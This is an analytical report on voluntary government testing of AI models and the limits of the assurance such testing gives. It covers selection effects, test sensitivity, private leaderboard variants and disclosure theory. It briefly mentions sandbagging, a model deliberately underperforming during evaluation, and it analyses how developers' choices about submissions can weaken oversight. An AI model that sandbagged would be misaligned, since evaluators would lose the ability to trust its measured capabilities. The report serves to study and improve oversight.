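# Voluntary government testing of AI models: selection effects and the limits of the assurance it gives

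## What is voluntary government testing of AI, and what would assurance from it require?

In voluntary government testing of AI, a public body evaluates an AI model but gets access only if the developer, the company that trains the model and decides on its release, agrees. The testers look mainly for dangerous capabilities, which are abilities that could contribute to serious harm, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping to make biological weapons. Much of the work is pre-deployment evaluation, done before the developer releases a model outside the company, but the same bodies also test models already on the market.

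In the United States, the tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. In the United Kingdom, it is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which the government founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. Neither body licenses models or can order a developer to hand one over. The conclusions outsiders can draw from their results therefore depend on both the quality of the tests and what developers chose to submit.

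### The institutions and their agreements

Voluntary testing grew out of pledges made at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023, where governments and leading developers agreed that governments should help test the next generation of models before and after release. The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute the same year, and in 2024 the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into CAISI. He presented the change as a move away from using national security to justify regulation, but Tom's Hardware noted in *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* that the core work stayed much the same.

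On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated theirs to fit the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. NIST announced the new agreements in *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* and reported more than 40 completed evaluations to date, some of them on unreleased models.

CAISI tests models with experts from other federal agencies through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The Department of Energy (2024) announced the taskforce in November 2024 and listed members from the Commerce, Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Institutes of Health. By May 2026, NIST counted participants from more than ten agencies. In slides from March 2026, NIST (2026) described CAISI as the government's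 central hub for model testing and listed memoranda of understanding with frontier labs, the developers of the most capable models. Such memoranda normally record what the parties intend and contain little that either side can enforce.

CAISI is small, and its position is unsettled. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's, according to the Associated Press in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In April 2026 the administration hired a director and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. By October 2026 the administration had renamed the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), using President Trump's preferred term for artificial intelligence. The agreements of May 2026 use the old name, CAISI.

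NIST assigns the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified evaluations, with a focus on "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opened a second channel in which the security agencies have the larger role. It gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to design a voluntary framework with developers. The classified process was to include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model", and the Director of the NSA makes that determination.

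Under the framework, a developer could ask the government whether a model still in development is covered. It could then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order does not authorise mandatory licensing. Its threshold covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help with biological weapons but was poor at hacking would fall outside it and be left to CAISI's own agreements. On 3 August 2026 a White House official confirmed that the administration had finalised the framework but gave no details of its contents, according to the CBS News report *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

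### One test, step by step

In voluntary testing, the developer decides which models to offer the government and when. The May 2026 agreements allow evaluation before release, but NIST's announcement of them mentions no duty to submit any particular model.

The two sides then agree on what the testers may examine, who will see the results and how the testers must protect the developer's secrets. The developer can decline terms it dislikes, and outsiders seldom learn what was agreed. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that developers typically use bespoke contracts when they give outside assessors non-public information, and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the assessment.

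Next the developer supplies a version of the model. Training produces a series of saved versions, called checkpoints, and later ones can behave differently from earlier ones. The product released to the public also has safeguards, such as refusal training, filters and monitoring, that restrict what users can get. According to NIST, developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards. This allows a better test of capability, because when a model refuses a request, the tester doesn't know whether it could have carried the request out. But it also means the testers examine something other than what the public will use. Within the agreed terms, the developer chooses which checkpoint to supply and how far to reduce the safeguards.

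The evaluators now try to draw the capability out of the model, which specialists call elicitation. They run private sets of tasks and "red-team" the model, attacking it as a determined misuser would. Experts from other agencies can join through TRAINS, and the agreements allow for work in classified settings, where testers can presumably use knowledge about weapons or intrusion methods that they could not share with a company. They may also try to measure uplift, the difference a model makes to what a person can accomplish. The methods for measuring it are still being developed. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a first draft of government guidance, opened for public comment only on 24 November 2026. The developer has the least control at this stage, although the testers still rely on it for working access and documentation.

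Finally, the findings go back to the developer, which decides whether to change the model, delay it or release it as it stands. Brundage and colleagues cite pre-deployment tests in which UK AISI and CAISI identified safety issues that developers then addressed before release. But the agreements only encourage what NIST calls "voluntary product improvements".

### What counts as assurance

Assurance is justified confidence, for someone other than the developer, that a stated claim about a model is true. It requires a claim specific enough that it could be false, relevant evidence, and an assessor independent of the developer. A developer's own safety report may contain a clear claim and good evidence but still not give outsiders assurance, because they cannot tell what the developer left out.

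Government testers are independent in some ways but not in others. Governments fund CAISI and UK AISI, so the testers avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own auditor. But they need the developer's goodwill to get access to its models. They may also lack independence from politicians who want the industry to succeed. In October 2026, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official cited coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Some critics told the Associated Press that closer ties could lead officials to alter or mute findings in deference to the industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money.

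Brundage and colleagues grade the strength of an assessment on a scale of four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). They designed the scale for private auditors assessing whole companies, a larger task than a government test of one model. It is still useful here because they describe what the assessor must take on trust at each level.

| Level | Time and access | What assessors can detect | What can still escape them |
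| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions of one system, plus a little internal information | Dangerous capabilities that standard methods bring out; basic failures of safeguards | Capabilities that need sophisticated elicitation; undisclosed systems; any intentional concealment |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least; some access to model internals, logs, decision records and staff | Negligence; cherry-picked test results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas outside the sample; sophisticated fraud |
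| AAL-3, high | Years; full access to all models and authority to examine any area of concern | Most concealment and corner-cutting; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself; compromised hardware supply chains |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, hardware checks, short-notice inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new evasion techniques; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

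In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues considered AAL-1 the highest level reached in existing practice and the top two levels not yet feasible. Judging by NIST's description, a CAISI test is closest to AAL-1. It covers a particular model, and the description includes nothing about reading the developer's decision records or interviewing its staff. When a developer removes every safeguard for the testers, that aspect of their access is closer to AAL-2.

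CAISI's budget limits how much further it could go. Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 engagement costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 engagement costs $1 million or more. If government costs were similar, CAISI's whole budget would pay for at most ten AAL-2 audits a year.

### Three claims that a clean result might support

If the evaluators find nothing alarming, the narrowest claim they can make is that this version of the model showed no dangerous capability in these tests. Brundage and colleagues give an example of wording appropriate to AAL-1: in a three-week evaluation through an API (a channel for sending queries to the model), the auditors found no evidence that the system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks. The duration, the form of access and the word "reliably" are all part of the claim, so a press summary that omits them changes it.

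Customers and ministers usually want to know whether the released product is acceptably safe. A clean result obtained without safeguards is partial evidence that it is. If skilled testers could not get help with a cyberattack from the bare model, ordinary users will probably not get it from the same model behind filters. This inference fails if the developer trained the model further after the test, or connected it to tools that the testers did not have. AAL-2 is the first level on the scale that includes checking that the deployed model is the one the auditors examined. If the testers do find the capability, the product's safety depends on its safeguards, which a test with the safeguards off does not assess. Somebody must also decide what level of risk is acceptable, because measuring the model cannot settle that.

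The broadest claim is that the industry's models are acceptably safe. Supporting it would require results for the models that nobody submitted, including any that developers use only internally, or a good reason to think that they resemble the submitted ones. Where developers choose what to submit, the results may have a selection effect, which is a distortion that arises when the cases examined differ systematically from those not examined. Testing the submitted models more thoroughly would not remove the distortion.

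### Why finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding something

Even for a single version of a model, testing can show that an ability is present more easily than that it is absent. If evaluators get the model to break into a well-defended test network just once, it can do that, unless the test was faulty. If they fail, either the model lacks the ability or they did not manage to bring it out.

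How much a failure should reassure anyone depends on the sensitivity of the test, the probability that it flags a model that really has the dangerous capability. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the capability, and *s* the sensitivity. Assume for simplicity that the test never raises a false alarm. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the model has the capability after a clean result is

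*p*(1 − *s*) / [*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)].

If *p* is 30% and the sensitivity *s* is 90%, a clean result lowers the probability to about 4%, but if *s* is 50%, it lowers it only to about 18%. A positive result would raise it to certainty in either case. These inputs are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. To measure *s* directly, testers would need models that certainly have the capability, and for the most advanced capabilities there may be few or none.

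Sensitivity is probably often well below 100%. Testers have limited time, and a capability may appear only with better prompting or tools than they used. A model may also perform below its ability during a test, which researchers call sandbagging; Brundage and colleagues place investigating it at AAL-2. AI agents, which carry out many steps without human prompting, are also difficult to test. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluation, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act, and that an evaluator who checks only the final result can miss a huge mistake made along the way.

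### The dispute over voluntariness

Critics argue that voluntary testing gives weak assurance even when the testers are skilled. Developers choose which models and versions to submit and when, no one is required to act on the findings, and access lasts only while developers cooperate. The Federation of American Scientists, in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), objects to accepting the high-stakes outputs of AI entirely on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told the Associated Press that independent checks grow weaker when laboratories police their own models and the government's role in testing stays unclear. Writing about audits in general, Brundage and colleagues warn that if only some companies take part, the responsible ones bear a cost their competitors avoid, and the public remains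 exposed to the least responsible companies.

Defenders reply that consent brings expertise, trust and kinds of access that a legal order might not. A developer that trusts the testers can show them an unreleased model, remove its safeguards and explain how it works, while a company under compulsion might supply little more than the law demands. The developer also benefits, which gives it a reason to take part again. Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, said that CAISI's technical, scientific and national security expertise complements the company's internal testing, as NewsGhana reported in *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*. Defenders can also point to problems that developers fixed before release after government tests, and to the need to keep up with a fast-moving technology. NIST says that it drafted the agreements to be flexible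 enough for a rapid response to new advances.

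## What can results from submitted models tell us about all models?

When developers choose which models to submit, the results may misrepresent the ones they withhold. Elementary probability is enough to show how large this selection effect can be.

### A simple model of selection

Consider all the models that developers build in a given period. Let *D* mean that a model has a dangerous capability, *S* that its developer submits it, and *F* that the test flags it. Testers can flag only what they receive, so the chance of catching a dangerous model is

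P(*S* and *F* | *D*) = P(*S* | *D*) × P(*F* | *S*, *D*).

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(*S* | *D*) is the share of dangerous models that developers submit. The last factor is the test's sensitivity, the only factor that better testing improves. If developers submit 40% of dangerous models, even a perfect test catches no more than 40% of them.

Suppose developers build 1,000 models, 200 of which are dangerous. The test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and never flags a "safe" model (one that lacks the dangerous capability). If developers submitted every model, the testers would catch 160 of the 200 dangerous ones. The other 40 would be among the 840 models that passed, so a model that passed would have a 4.8% chance of being dangerous.

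If developers submit 40% of the 200 dangerous models and 90% of the 800 safe ones, the testers receive 80 dangerous models and 720 safe ones. They catch 64, which is 32% of all the dangerous models. A submitted model that passes has a 2.2% probability of being dangerous (16 of 736). This is lower than under universal testing, but only because developers withheld most of the dangerous models. Of the 200 models they withheld, 120 (60%) are dangerous. A customer who knows that the government has not flagged a model, but not whether anyone tested it, should put the probability of danger at 14.5% (136 of 936).

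Developers could also submit dangerous models at a higher rate than safe ones. If they submit 90% of dangerous models and 40% of safe ones, the testers catch 72% of all dangerous models. The probability of being dangerous is then 4% for an unsubmitted model and 6.5% for any unflagged model, submitted or not. It is higher for a submitted model that passes, at 10.1%, because the testers received so many dangerous models and missed a fifth of them.

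| | Developers submit everything | Developers submit a random 80% | Developers hold dangerous models back | Developers favour dangerous models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all models submitted | 100% | 80% | 80% | 50% |
| Share of dangerous models caught | 80% | 64% | 32% | 72% |
| Chance of danger: submitted and passed | 4.8% | 4.8% | 2.2% | 10.1% |
| Chance of danger: not submitted | no such models | 20% | 60% | 4% |
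| Chance of danger: not flagged | 4.8% | 8.3% | 14.5% | 6.5% |

The overall participation rate is a poor guide to how many dangerous models testers catch. Testers see 80% of all models when developers hold back the dangerous ones and 50% when developers preferentially submit them, yet they catch less than half as many dangerous models in the first case. The case where a random 80% of models are submitted separates the effect of incomplete coverage from the effect of selection. Incomplete coverage alone lowers detection from 80% to 64%, and selection lowers it further to 32%.

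Improving the test does little to change this. If developers hold dangerous models back, raising the test's sensitivity to 100% increases the share of dangerous models detected from 32% to 40%, and lowers the chance that an unflagged model is dangerous from 14.5% to 13%. Most of the remaining danger is in models that developers never submitted.

### Which way does the selection run?

The same arithmetic, done in odds, shows what to infer when a developer does not submit a model. The prior odds of danger in the example are 200 to 800, or 0.25. Non-submission multiplies these odds by the rate at which developers withhold dangerous models, divided by the rate at which they withhold safe ones. If developers withhold 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, the odds rise to 1.5, which is a probability of 60%. If the rates are reversed, the odds fall to about 0.04. If the two rates were equal,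 non-submission would not change the odds.

Because developers choose which models to submit, the results may be unrepresentative, but this alone does not show that they are too reassuring. The direction of any bias is an empirical question. A developer that expects a bad result has an obvious motive not to submit its model. There are also reasons for the most capable models to reach the testers first. Government specialists presumably care most about the strongest systems, and developers have the most to gain from outside expertise when a model can do something new. Executive Order 14409 adds another reason for cyber capabilities, because its framework provides for early government access to models that pass a capability threshold.

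Both patterns could hold at once. The leading developers might submit their most capable models while a less careful competitor submits nothing. A single developer might submit its flagship but withhold a specialised internal model. Submission rates can also differ by hazard. Governments might receive most of the models capable of cyberattacks but miss one with unusual knowledge of biology. An average over these cases could show no bias and still be badly wrong for each one. To determine the direction of the bias, one would need to know which models existed as well as which ones governments tested.

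### What the results establish without a guess about selection

The 60% and the 4% both depend on submission rates that outsiders do not know. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski 2026) describes a method econometricians have for drawing conclusions without such numbers. They start by assuming nothing about why some data are missing, then work out what range of answers remains possible.

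Suppose that 20 models exist, that governments test 12 of them, and that the tests flag one. Assume for now that the test is perfect. One model is certainly dangerous. The eight untested models could all be safe, which makes the true share 1 in 20, or they could all be dangerous, which makes it 9 in 20. The share therefore lies between 5% and 45%. In symbols,

P(*D*) = P(*D* | *S*) P(*S*) + P(*D* | not *S*) P(not *S*) = (1/12)(12/20) + *x*(8/20),

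where *x* is the share of untested models that are dangerous. The data put no limit on *x*, so it can be anything from 0 to 1.

The range is 40 percentage points wide because 40% of the models went untested. Testing at a larger scale doesn't narrow it if the same share goes untested. With 200 models, 120 tests and 10 flags, the bounds are still 5% and 45%. Manski distinguishes this kind of uncertainty, an identification problem, from statistical imprecision, which shrinks as a sample grows. An identification problem persists because a larger sample also has more missing cases. An imperfect test widens the range further. In the 200-model example, if the test's sensitivity is known only to be at least 50%, the tested models could include roughly twice as many dangerous ones as the testers flagged, and the upper bound rises to about 50%.

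A single estimate requires an assumption, usually that data are missing at random. Here, that would mean that whether a model is submitted is unrelated to whether it is dangerous, and the estimate would be 1 in 12, or 8.3%. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) introduces the same problem through a study of homeless people, in which a researcher wants to know how many have a home six months later but cannot locate some of them. Losing touch with the researcher may well be related to housing, so the missing people may not have fared like the others. Manski considers the assumption highly credible only in an ideal randomised experiment. Testers could make it credible for AI by drawing models at random from a complete list, but developers would have to agree in advance to let them test any model drawn.

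Some assumptions about untested models narrow the range without reducing it to a single figure. If untested models are at least as likely to be dangerous as tested ones, the range in the example becomes 8.3% to 45%, which is only slightly narrower. If they are at most as likely to be dangerous, it becomes 5% to 8.3%, but critics of voluntary testing would reject that assumption. A compromise might be to assume that untested models are at most three times as likely to be dangerous, which gives 5% to 15%, but the researcher would have to justify the factor of three. Stronger assumptions narrow the range but make the conclusion less credible, a trade-off Manski calls the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

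Epidemiologists and economists faced a very similar problem during the COVID-19 pandemic. In December 2020, Austria offered voluntary mass testing with somewhat imprecise rapid antigen tests. Ziegler (2020), in *How many people are infected?*, used the results to bound the share of people infected in each county, allowing for test errors and for people who stayed away. Weak assumptions about the direction of selection narrowed the bounds only a little, while somewhat stronger ones narrowed them a great deal. In early COVID-19 data, *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) had more success in narrowing the bounds with an assumption about direction alone. It sets limits on the assumed sensitivity of the test and on how selectively people get tested, because researchers can justify such limits without assuming how common the infection is. The same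 approach makes sense for AI. Evidence about developers' incentives and past conduct can inform assumptions about how much more likely they are to submit a safe model than a dangerous one, whereas guessing directly how dangerous untested models are assumes the answer.

Researchers can sometimes estimate selection from the results themselves. Benatia, Godefroy and Lewis (2024), in *Estimating population infection rates from non-random testing data*, examined how the share of positive COVID-19 tests changed as US states tested more or fewer people. They used that relationship to estimate that there were 12 infections in the population for every case that testing identified during the first wave. Surveys of antibodies in the blood, which provided an independent check, gave similar estimates.

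The approach used by Benatia and colleagues could be adapted to AI by checking whether the share of tested models that are flagged rises or falls when a new group of developers joins, as three did at CAISI in May 2026. A rise would suggest that the models previously missing from testing were more dangerous than those tested. But it could also occur because newer models are generally more capable, whoever builds them. The data are also much thinner, since Benatia and colleagues had daily figures from many states, while governments have tested a few dozen models at most. The comparison would also need counts of tested and flagged models for each period.

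### Choosing among versions of one model

Selection can also happen within a single submission. A developer has many versions of a model, and the same version can score differently each time it is tested because its answers vary or the testers happen to choose different tasks. If the developer gets scores for several versions and reports only the lowest score for a dangerous capability, that score will understate what the versions can do, even if they are all equally capable.

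If G(*x*) is the chance that one score falls below *x*, the chance that the lowest of *N* independent scores does so is

1 − (1 − G(*x*))^*N*.

This is larger than G(*x*) whenever *N* is at least 2 and G(*x*) is strictly between 0 and 1. If the noise is normally distributed, the lowest of 10 scores is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the true mean. The lowest of two is 0.56 below it and the lowest of 50 is 2.25 below it, so the first few extra attempts reduce the lowest score the most.

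The effect is more serious when a threshold determines whether a model counts as dangerous. Suppose the threshold is a score of 50, and every version has a true score of 55, with test scores varying around it by a standard deviation of 5. A single test gives a falsely reassuring score below 50 about 16% of the time. A developer that takes ten scores and keeps the lowest gets one below 50 about 82% of the time, and that lowest score averages 47.3. This happens even though no score is falsified and all ten tests are equally accurate.

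A fresh test of the chosen version removes this bias. Its new score will average 55 again, because luck in the old score doesn't affect the new one. If the versions really differ in capability, however, retesting will confirm that the chosen one is weaker. The score is then accurate for that version, and is misleading only if the developer releases a different one.

### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

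The best-documented case of selection among versions in AI comes from Chatbot Arena, a commercial leaderboard where members of the public enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site scores each model from these votes with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates a model's strength from its wins and losses, adjusting for the strength of its opponents. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined data on about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. The paper acknowledges that several of the researchers, including the two lead authors, worked at Cohere, a developer whose models compete on the leaderboard.

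For *The Leaderboard Illusion*, researchers looked for models under private test by collecting 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asking each anonymous model who had trained it. They attributed 27 private variants on the main board to Meta, all in the month before it launched its Llama 4 models, and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 on the board for image tasks. The attributions rely on the models' own answers, which the researchers concede is approximate, and the sampling period coincided with Meta's launch. Providers did not have to publish the results of all their variants. According to the paper's later conference version, the provider with 27 variants made only one model public, and it ranked second on the board.

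Singh and colleagues could not see the scores of other companies' private variants, so they estimated how much this helped with a simulation and a small live experiment. The simulation drew variants around an average score of 1200 and recorded the best. The paper reports the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 50 points for 20 variants in the text and about 100 points for 10 in a summary.

In the live experiment, two identical copies of one Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The margins of error were around 20 to 30 points, and the intervals overlap in both pairs. If these are 95% intervals, two identical copies would differ by about 12 points on average by chance. The 17-point gap between the identical copies is therefore unremarkable, though it was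 enough to move a model past four others.

LMArena, the organisation that runs the board, disputed the paper in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy, public since March 2024, let any provider test as many variants as capacity allowed. It estimated that the selection bias after 50 tests and 3,000 votes was only about 11 points, and that it shrank as new votes came in. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, objected that the simulation mixed real differences between variants with random error. The note also argued that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's purpose.

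I think this objection explains most of the disagreement about size. LMArena simulated identical submissions, so its 11 points measure only luck, while the larger figures also include the benefit of choosing a variant that is actually better. LMArena accepted that new scores need some caution. If a provider had tested more than 10 models in parallel, it planned to mark the scores as provisional until they had received 2,000 fresh votes after release.

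The Chatbot Arena case is good evidence that developers will try many versions of a model when a score matters commercially and the rules let them choose which to submit. The size of the gain there is a poor guide to what developers could gain in government testing. Votes on Chatbot Arena are plentiful and easy to collect, whereas testing whether a model helps with biological weapons requires scarce specialists, so a government is unlikely to test 27 versions of one model. A developer could also screen versions with its own noisy test and submit the one that scores lowest for dangerous capability. Luck in that test would not carry over to the government's result, provided the errors in the two tests are independent, because the government would be taking a fresh measurement of the chosen version, like the one LMArena relied on.

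The gap between the version tested and the version released does carry over from leaderboards to government testing. A company that picks its best-scoring variant for a leaderboard and sells that variant misleads nobody about its quality, but Singh and colleagues point out that the board did not guarantee that customers could use the version it ranked. In a test for dangerous capabilities, the version with the most reassuring result may be a poor guide to a product that has had further training. How much successive checkpoints differ has to be checked in the testing record. Outsiders would at least need to know how many versions the testers examined and which one the developer released. Singh and colleagues recommended a similar rule for the leaderboard, under which developers could not withdraw scores after submission and would have to disclose the number of private variants.

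### Antidepressant trials and the value of a complete file

In most fields, nobody can measure a selection effect directly because there are no data on the missing cases. Antidepressant trials are an exception. A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must report the results of all its Phase II and III trials, the main studies before approval, to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA also receives the trial plans in advance, so a company cannot easily hide a failed trial or later change what it set out to measure. In 2008, the psychiatrist Erick Turner and his colleagues published a comparison of the FDA's records with the results that doctors read in journals.

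*Reporting bias in medical research* gives the counts from a study that matched 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving more than 12,000 patients, to their publications, if any. The FDA judged 38 trials positive, and journals published 37 of them. It judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Journals published only 14 of these, and 11 of the 14 conveyed a positive result. A doctor who read every published trial would have concluded that 94% were positive, while the FDA judged 51% of all the trials positive.

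The distortion also made the drugs seem more effective than they were. Their effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups in units of standard deviation, was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the FDA's file, as Turner, Cipriani and colleagues recall in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022). Selective publication had inflated the benefit by about a third, though the drugs still outperformed placebo on the complete evidence.

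The bias varied widely from drug to drug. According to *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials*, no trials of fluoxetine (Prozac) were missing from the literature, compared with 60% of sertraline trials and 67% of bupropion trials. Yet the effect size for fluoxetine was still 10% lower in the FDA data than in the published data, because some articles reported analyses selectively. A government could likewise announce that it had tested every model from a developer and still leave a false impression if it described only some of the results.

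Their 2022 study repeated the exercise for four newer drugs, with 30 trials and 13,747 patients. Journals reported all 15 positive trials in line with the FDA's judgement, but only 7 of the 15 others (47%). The study put that last share at 11% for the older drugs. Journals overstated the effect size by 0.05, down from 0.10 for the older drugs, and the overstatement disappeared when the researchers counted only the doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved. Journals had begun to require advance registration of trials in 2005, and a 2007 US law required companies to register trials and report results. Turner and colleagues think such changes played a major role, but they allow that publicity and lawsuits might have improved reporting anyway.

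The comparison with AI has limits. Drug companies usually knew a trial's result before deciding whether to publish it, whereas a developer decides whether to submit a model before it has the government's result. The developer can run its own tests first, so a similar bias is possible, but only to the extent that those tests predict the government's findings. Authors and journal editors also influence which trials appear, and they have no obvious counterpart in government testing of AI. We also cannot assume that the bias runs in the same direction, because favourable trial results helped sell drugs, while developers may have reasons to submit their most capable models, as discussed above.

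The file is the most useful part of the comparison because, before Turner and his colleagues used it, a careful reader of the journals could suspect that trials were missing but could not tell how many, or what they had found. Outsiders who read about government tests of AI are in a similar position. NIST's count of more than 40 evaluations comes with no list of the models that developers built and did not submit, so readers cannot work out what share of models the testers received. A register of advanced models in development that noted which ones the testers received would let them do so, even if it contained no test results.

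## Does declining a test reveal that a developer has something to hide?

A public record of which models the testers received might also change what developers do. If customers could see that a developer had declined a test, they might think worse of its model, so developers with safe models would volunteer to avoid suspicion. Economists call this unravelling. It is the strongest theoretical reply to the worry about selection, because it implies that refusal is informative and that governments may not need to make testing compulsory. But it depends on strict conditions, and voluntary testing of AI meets few of them.

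### Why silence should unravel

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explained the idea with a seller of boxed apples. Buyers know that a box holds between 0 and 100 apples and that the seller knows the exact number. He may be vague or say nothing, but he cannot lie. Suppose he says that the box holds at least six. If it held seven, he would have said "at least seven" and charged more, so buyers conclude that it holds exactly six. If he says nothing, they conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with even three apples would have done better to say so. Buyers always assume the lowest number consistent with what he says, so he does best to disclose the exact number.

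The same reasoning applies to AI developers. Suppose models' safety levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1, each developer knows its own model's level, and customers pay an amount equal to the safety they expect. If nobody takes a test, customers expect 0.5 from every model, so any developer whose model is above 0.5 can gain by taking a test and publishing the result. Once they all do, the models without published results lie between 0 and 0.5 and average 0.25. Developers with models between 0.25 and 0.5 now gain from publishing a test result too, and once they do, the average for the remaining models falls to 0.125. This continues until only a developer whose model has a safety level of 0 has no reason to disclose.

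Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, proved a similar result for what he called a persuasion game. An interested party, such as a salesman or a regulated firm, chooses which facts to show to a consumer or a regulator. It can conceal facts but cannot misreport them. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing its behaviour alone, the audience uses "extreme skepticism" and assumes that anything withheld is unfavourable, so the interested party's best response is to disclose everything.

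This result does not require competition or reputation. Grossman considered a monopolist who would never deal with the same buyers again because such a seller has the greatest incentive to mislead. He concluded that a law requiring disclosure is unnecessary where disclosure is free. But he urged "extreme caution" about this conclusion because the result fails when disclosure is costly.

Disclosure must therefore be free, and the audience must be able to verify what the seller discloses, know that the seller has evidence, and draw the sceptical inference from silence. Milgrom pointed out that verification is demanding in his model, because the buyer must be able to check even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

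### How silence survives

Suppose that taking a test and publishing the result costs a developer an amount *c*. If every developer below some level *t* stays silent, the silent models average *t*/2, and customers pay that much for them. A developer exactly at *t* must be indifferent between the two choices, so

*t* − *c* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*c*.

With *c* = 0.1, developers stay silent if their model's safety is below 0.2. A developer whose model is at 0.15 could prove that it is safer than the silent average of 0.1, but it would spend 0.1 to raise its price by 0.05. Silence still lowers a model's expected safety from 0.5 to 0.1, but the developers of the very worst models are no longer the only ones who stay silent. If *c* is above 0.5, even the developer of a perfectly safe model stays silent.

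Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, studied company managers who withhold information, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without changing the firm's earnings. In his model, investors cannot tell whether a silent manager is hiding bad news or has no news. Suppose likewise that only half of developers have evidence about their models, that disclosure is free, and that a developer without evidence cannot prove that it has none. Silent models then come from two groups. The developers without evidence have models that average 0.5, while those hiding evidence have models below *t*, which average *t*/2. Customers pay the average over both groups, and a developer at *t* is indifferent when

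*t* = [½ × ½ + ½*t* × *t*/2] / [½ + ½*t*].

This simplifies to *t*² + 2*t* − 1 = 0, so *t* is about 0.41. Developers with evidence of safety below *t* stay silent because customers may assume they have no evidence to show. About 71% of silent developers do have none, so accusing a silent developer of hiding a bad result would usually be wrong.

In this model, even slight doubt about whether a developer has evidence lets some that have it stay silent. If 90% of developers have evidence, those below 0.24 stay silent, and if 99% have it, those below 0.09 do.

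Some developers also stay silent if some customers are not sceptical. Suppose half of customers still expect 0.5 from a model whose developer is silent, the other half reason correctly, and the price is the average of what the two groups would pay. Developers below one third then stay silent. The table compares these cases and adds one that combines a cost with missing evidence.

| Conditions | Developers with evidence who stay silent | Average safety of silent models |
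| --- | --- | --- |
| All conditions hold | Only the very worst | 0 |
| Disclosure costs 0.1 | Below 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Half of customers ignore silence | Below 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Half of developers have no evidence | Below 0.41 | 0.41 |
| Disclosure costs 0.1 and half of developers have no evidence | Below 0.52 | 0.42 |

In the last case, models whose developers decline to disclose are only slightly less safe on average than all models, at 0.42 compared with 0.5, so a customer who knew only that a developer had declined would learn very little.

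### Evidence from salad dressing and the laboratory

Sellers often do stay silent. In their survey of the field, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, Dranove and Jin (2010) treat the failure of unravelling as one of the main theoretical questions.

The US Nutrition Labeling and Education Act, which made nutrition labels compulsory on most foods, allowed a test of the theory. Mathios (2000), in *The Impact of Mandatory Disclosure Laws on Product Choices*, used labels and supermarket scanner data to study salad dressings before and after the law. While labels were voluntary, every low-fat dressing had one and most of the higher-fat dressings did not. Unravelling predicts this pattern, but the process stopped early. The unlabelled dressings varied widely in fat content, so shoppers could not use a missing label to tell a moderately fatty dressing from a very fatty one. When the law required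 labels on the fattest dressings, their sales fell significantly.

The new labels reduced sales of the fattest dressings, which suggests that shoppers had not assumed the worst about every unlabelled bottle. They may not have been naive, though, because shoppers who correctly guessed the average fat content of unlabelled dressings would also have turned away from the fattest on learning which they were. The cost of labelling probably does not explain much of the non-disclosure, because Mathios describes a market where sellers could disclose credibly and cheaply. Fat is also an imperfect measure of quality, since some people prefer a richer dressing.

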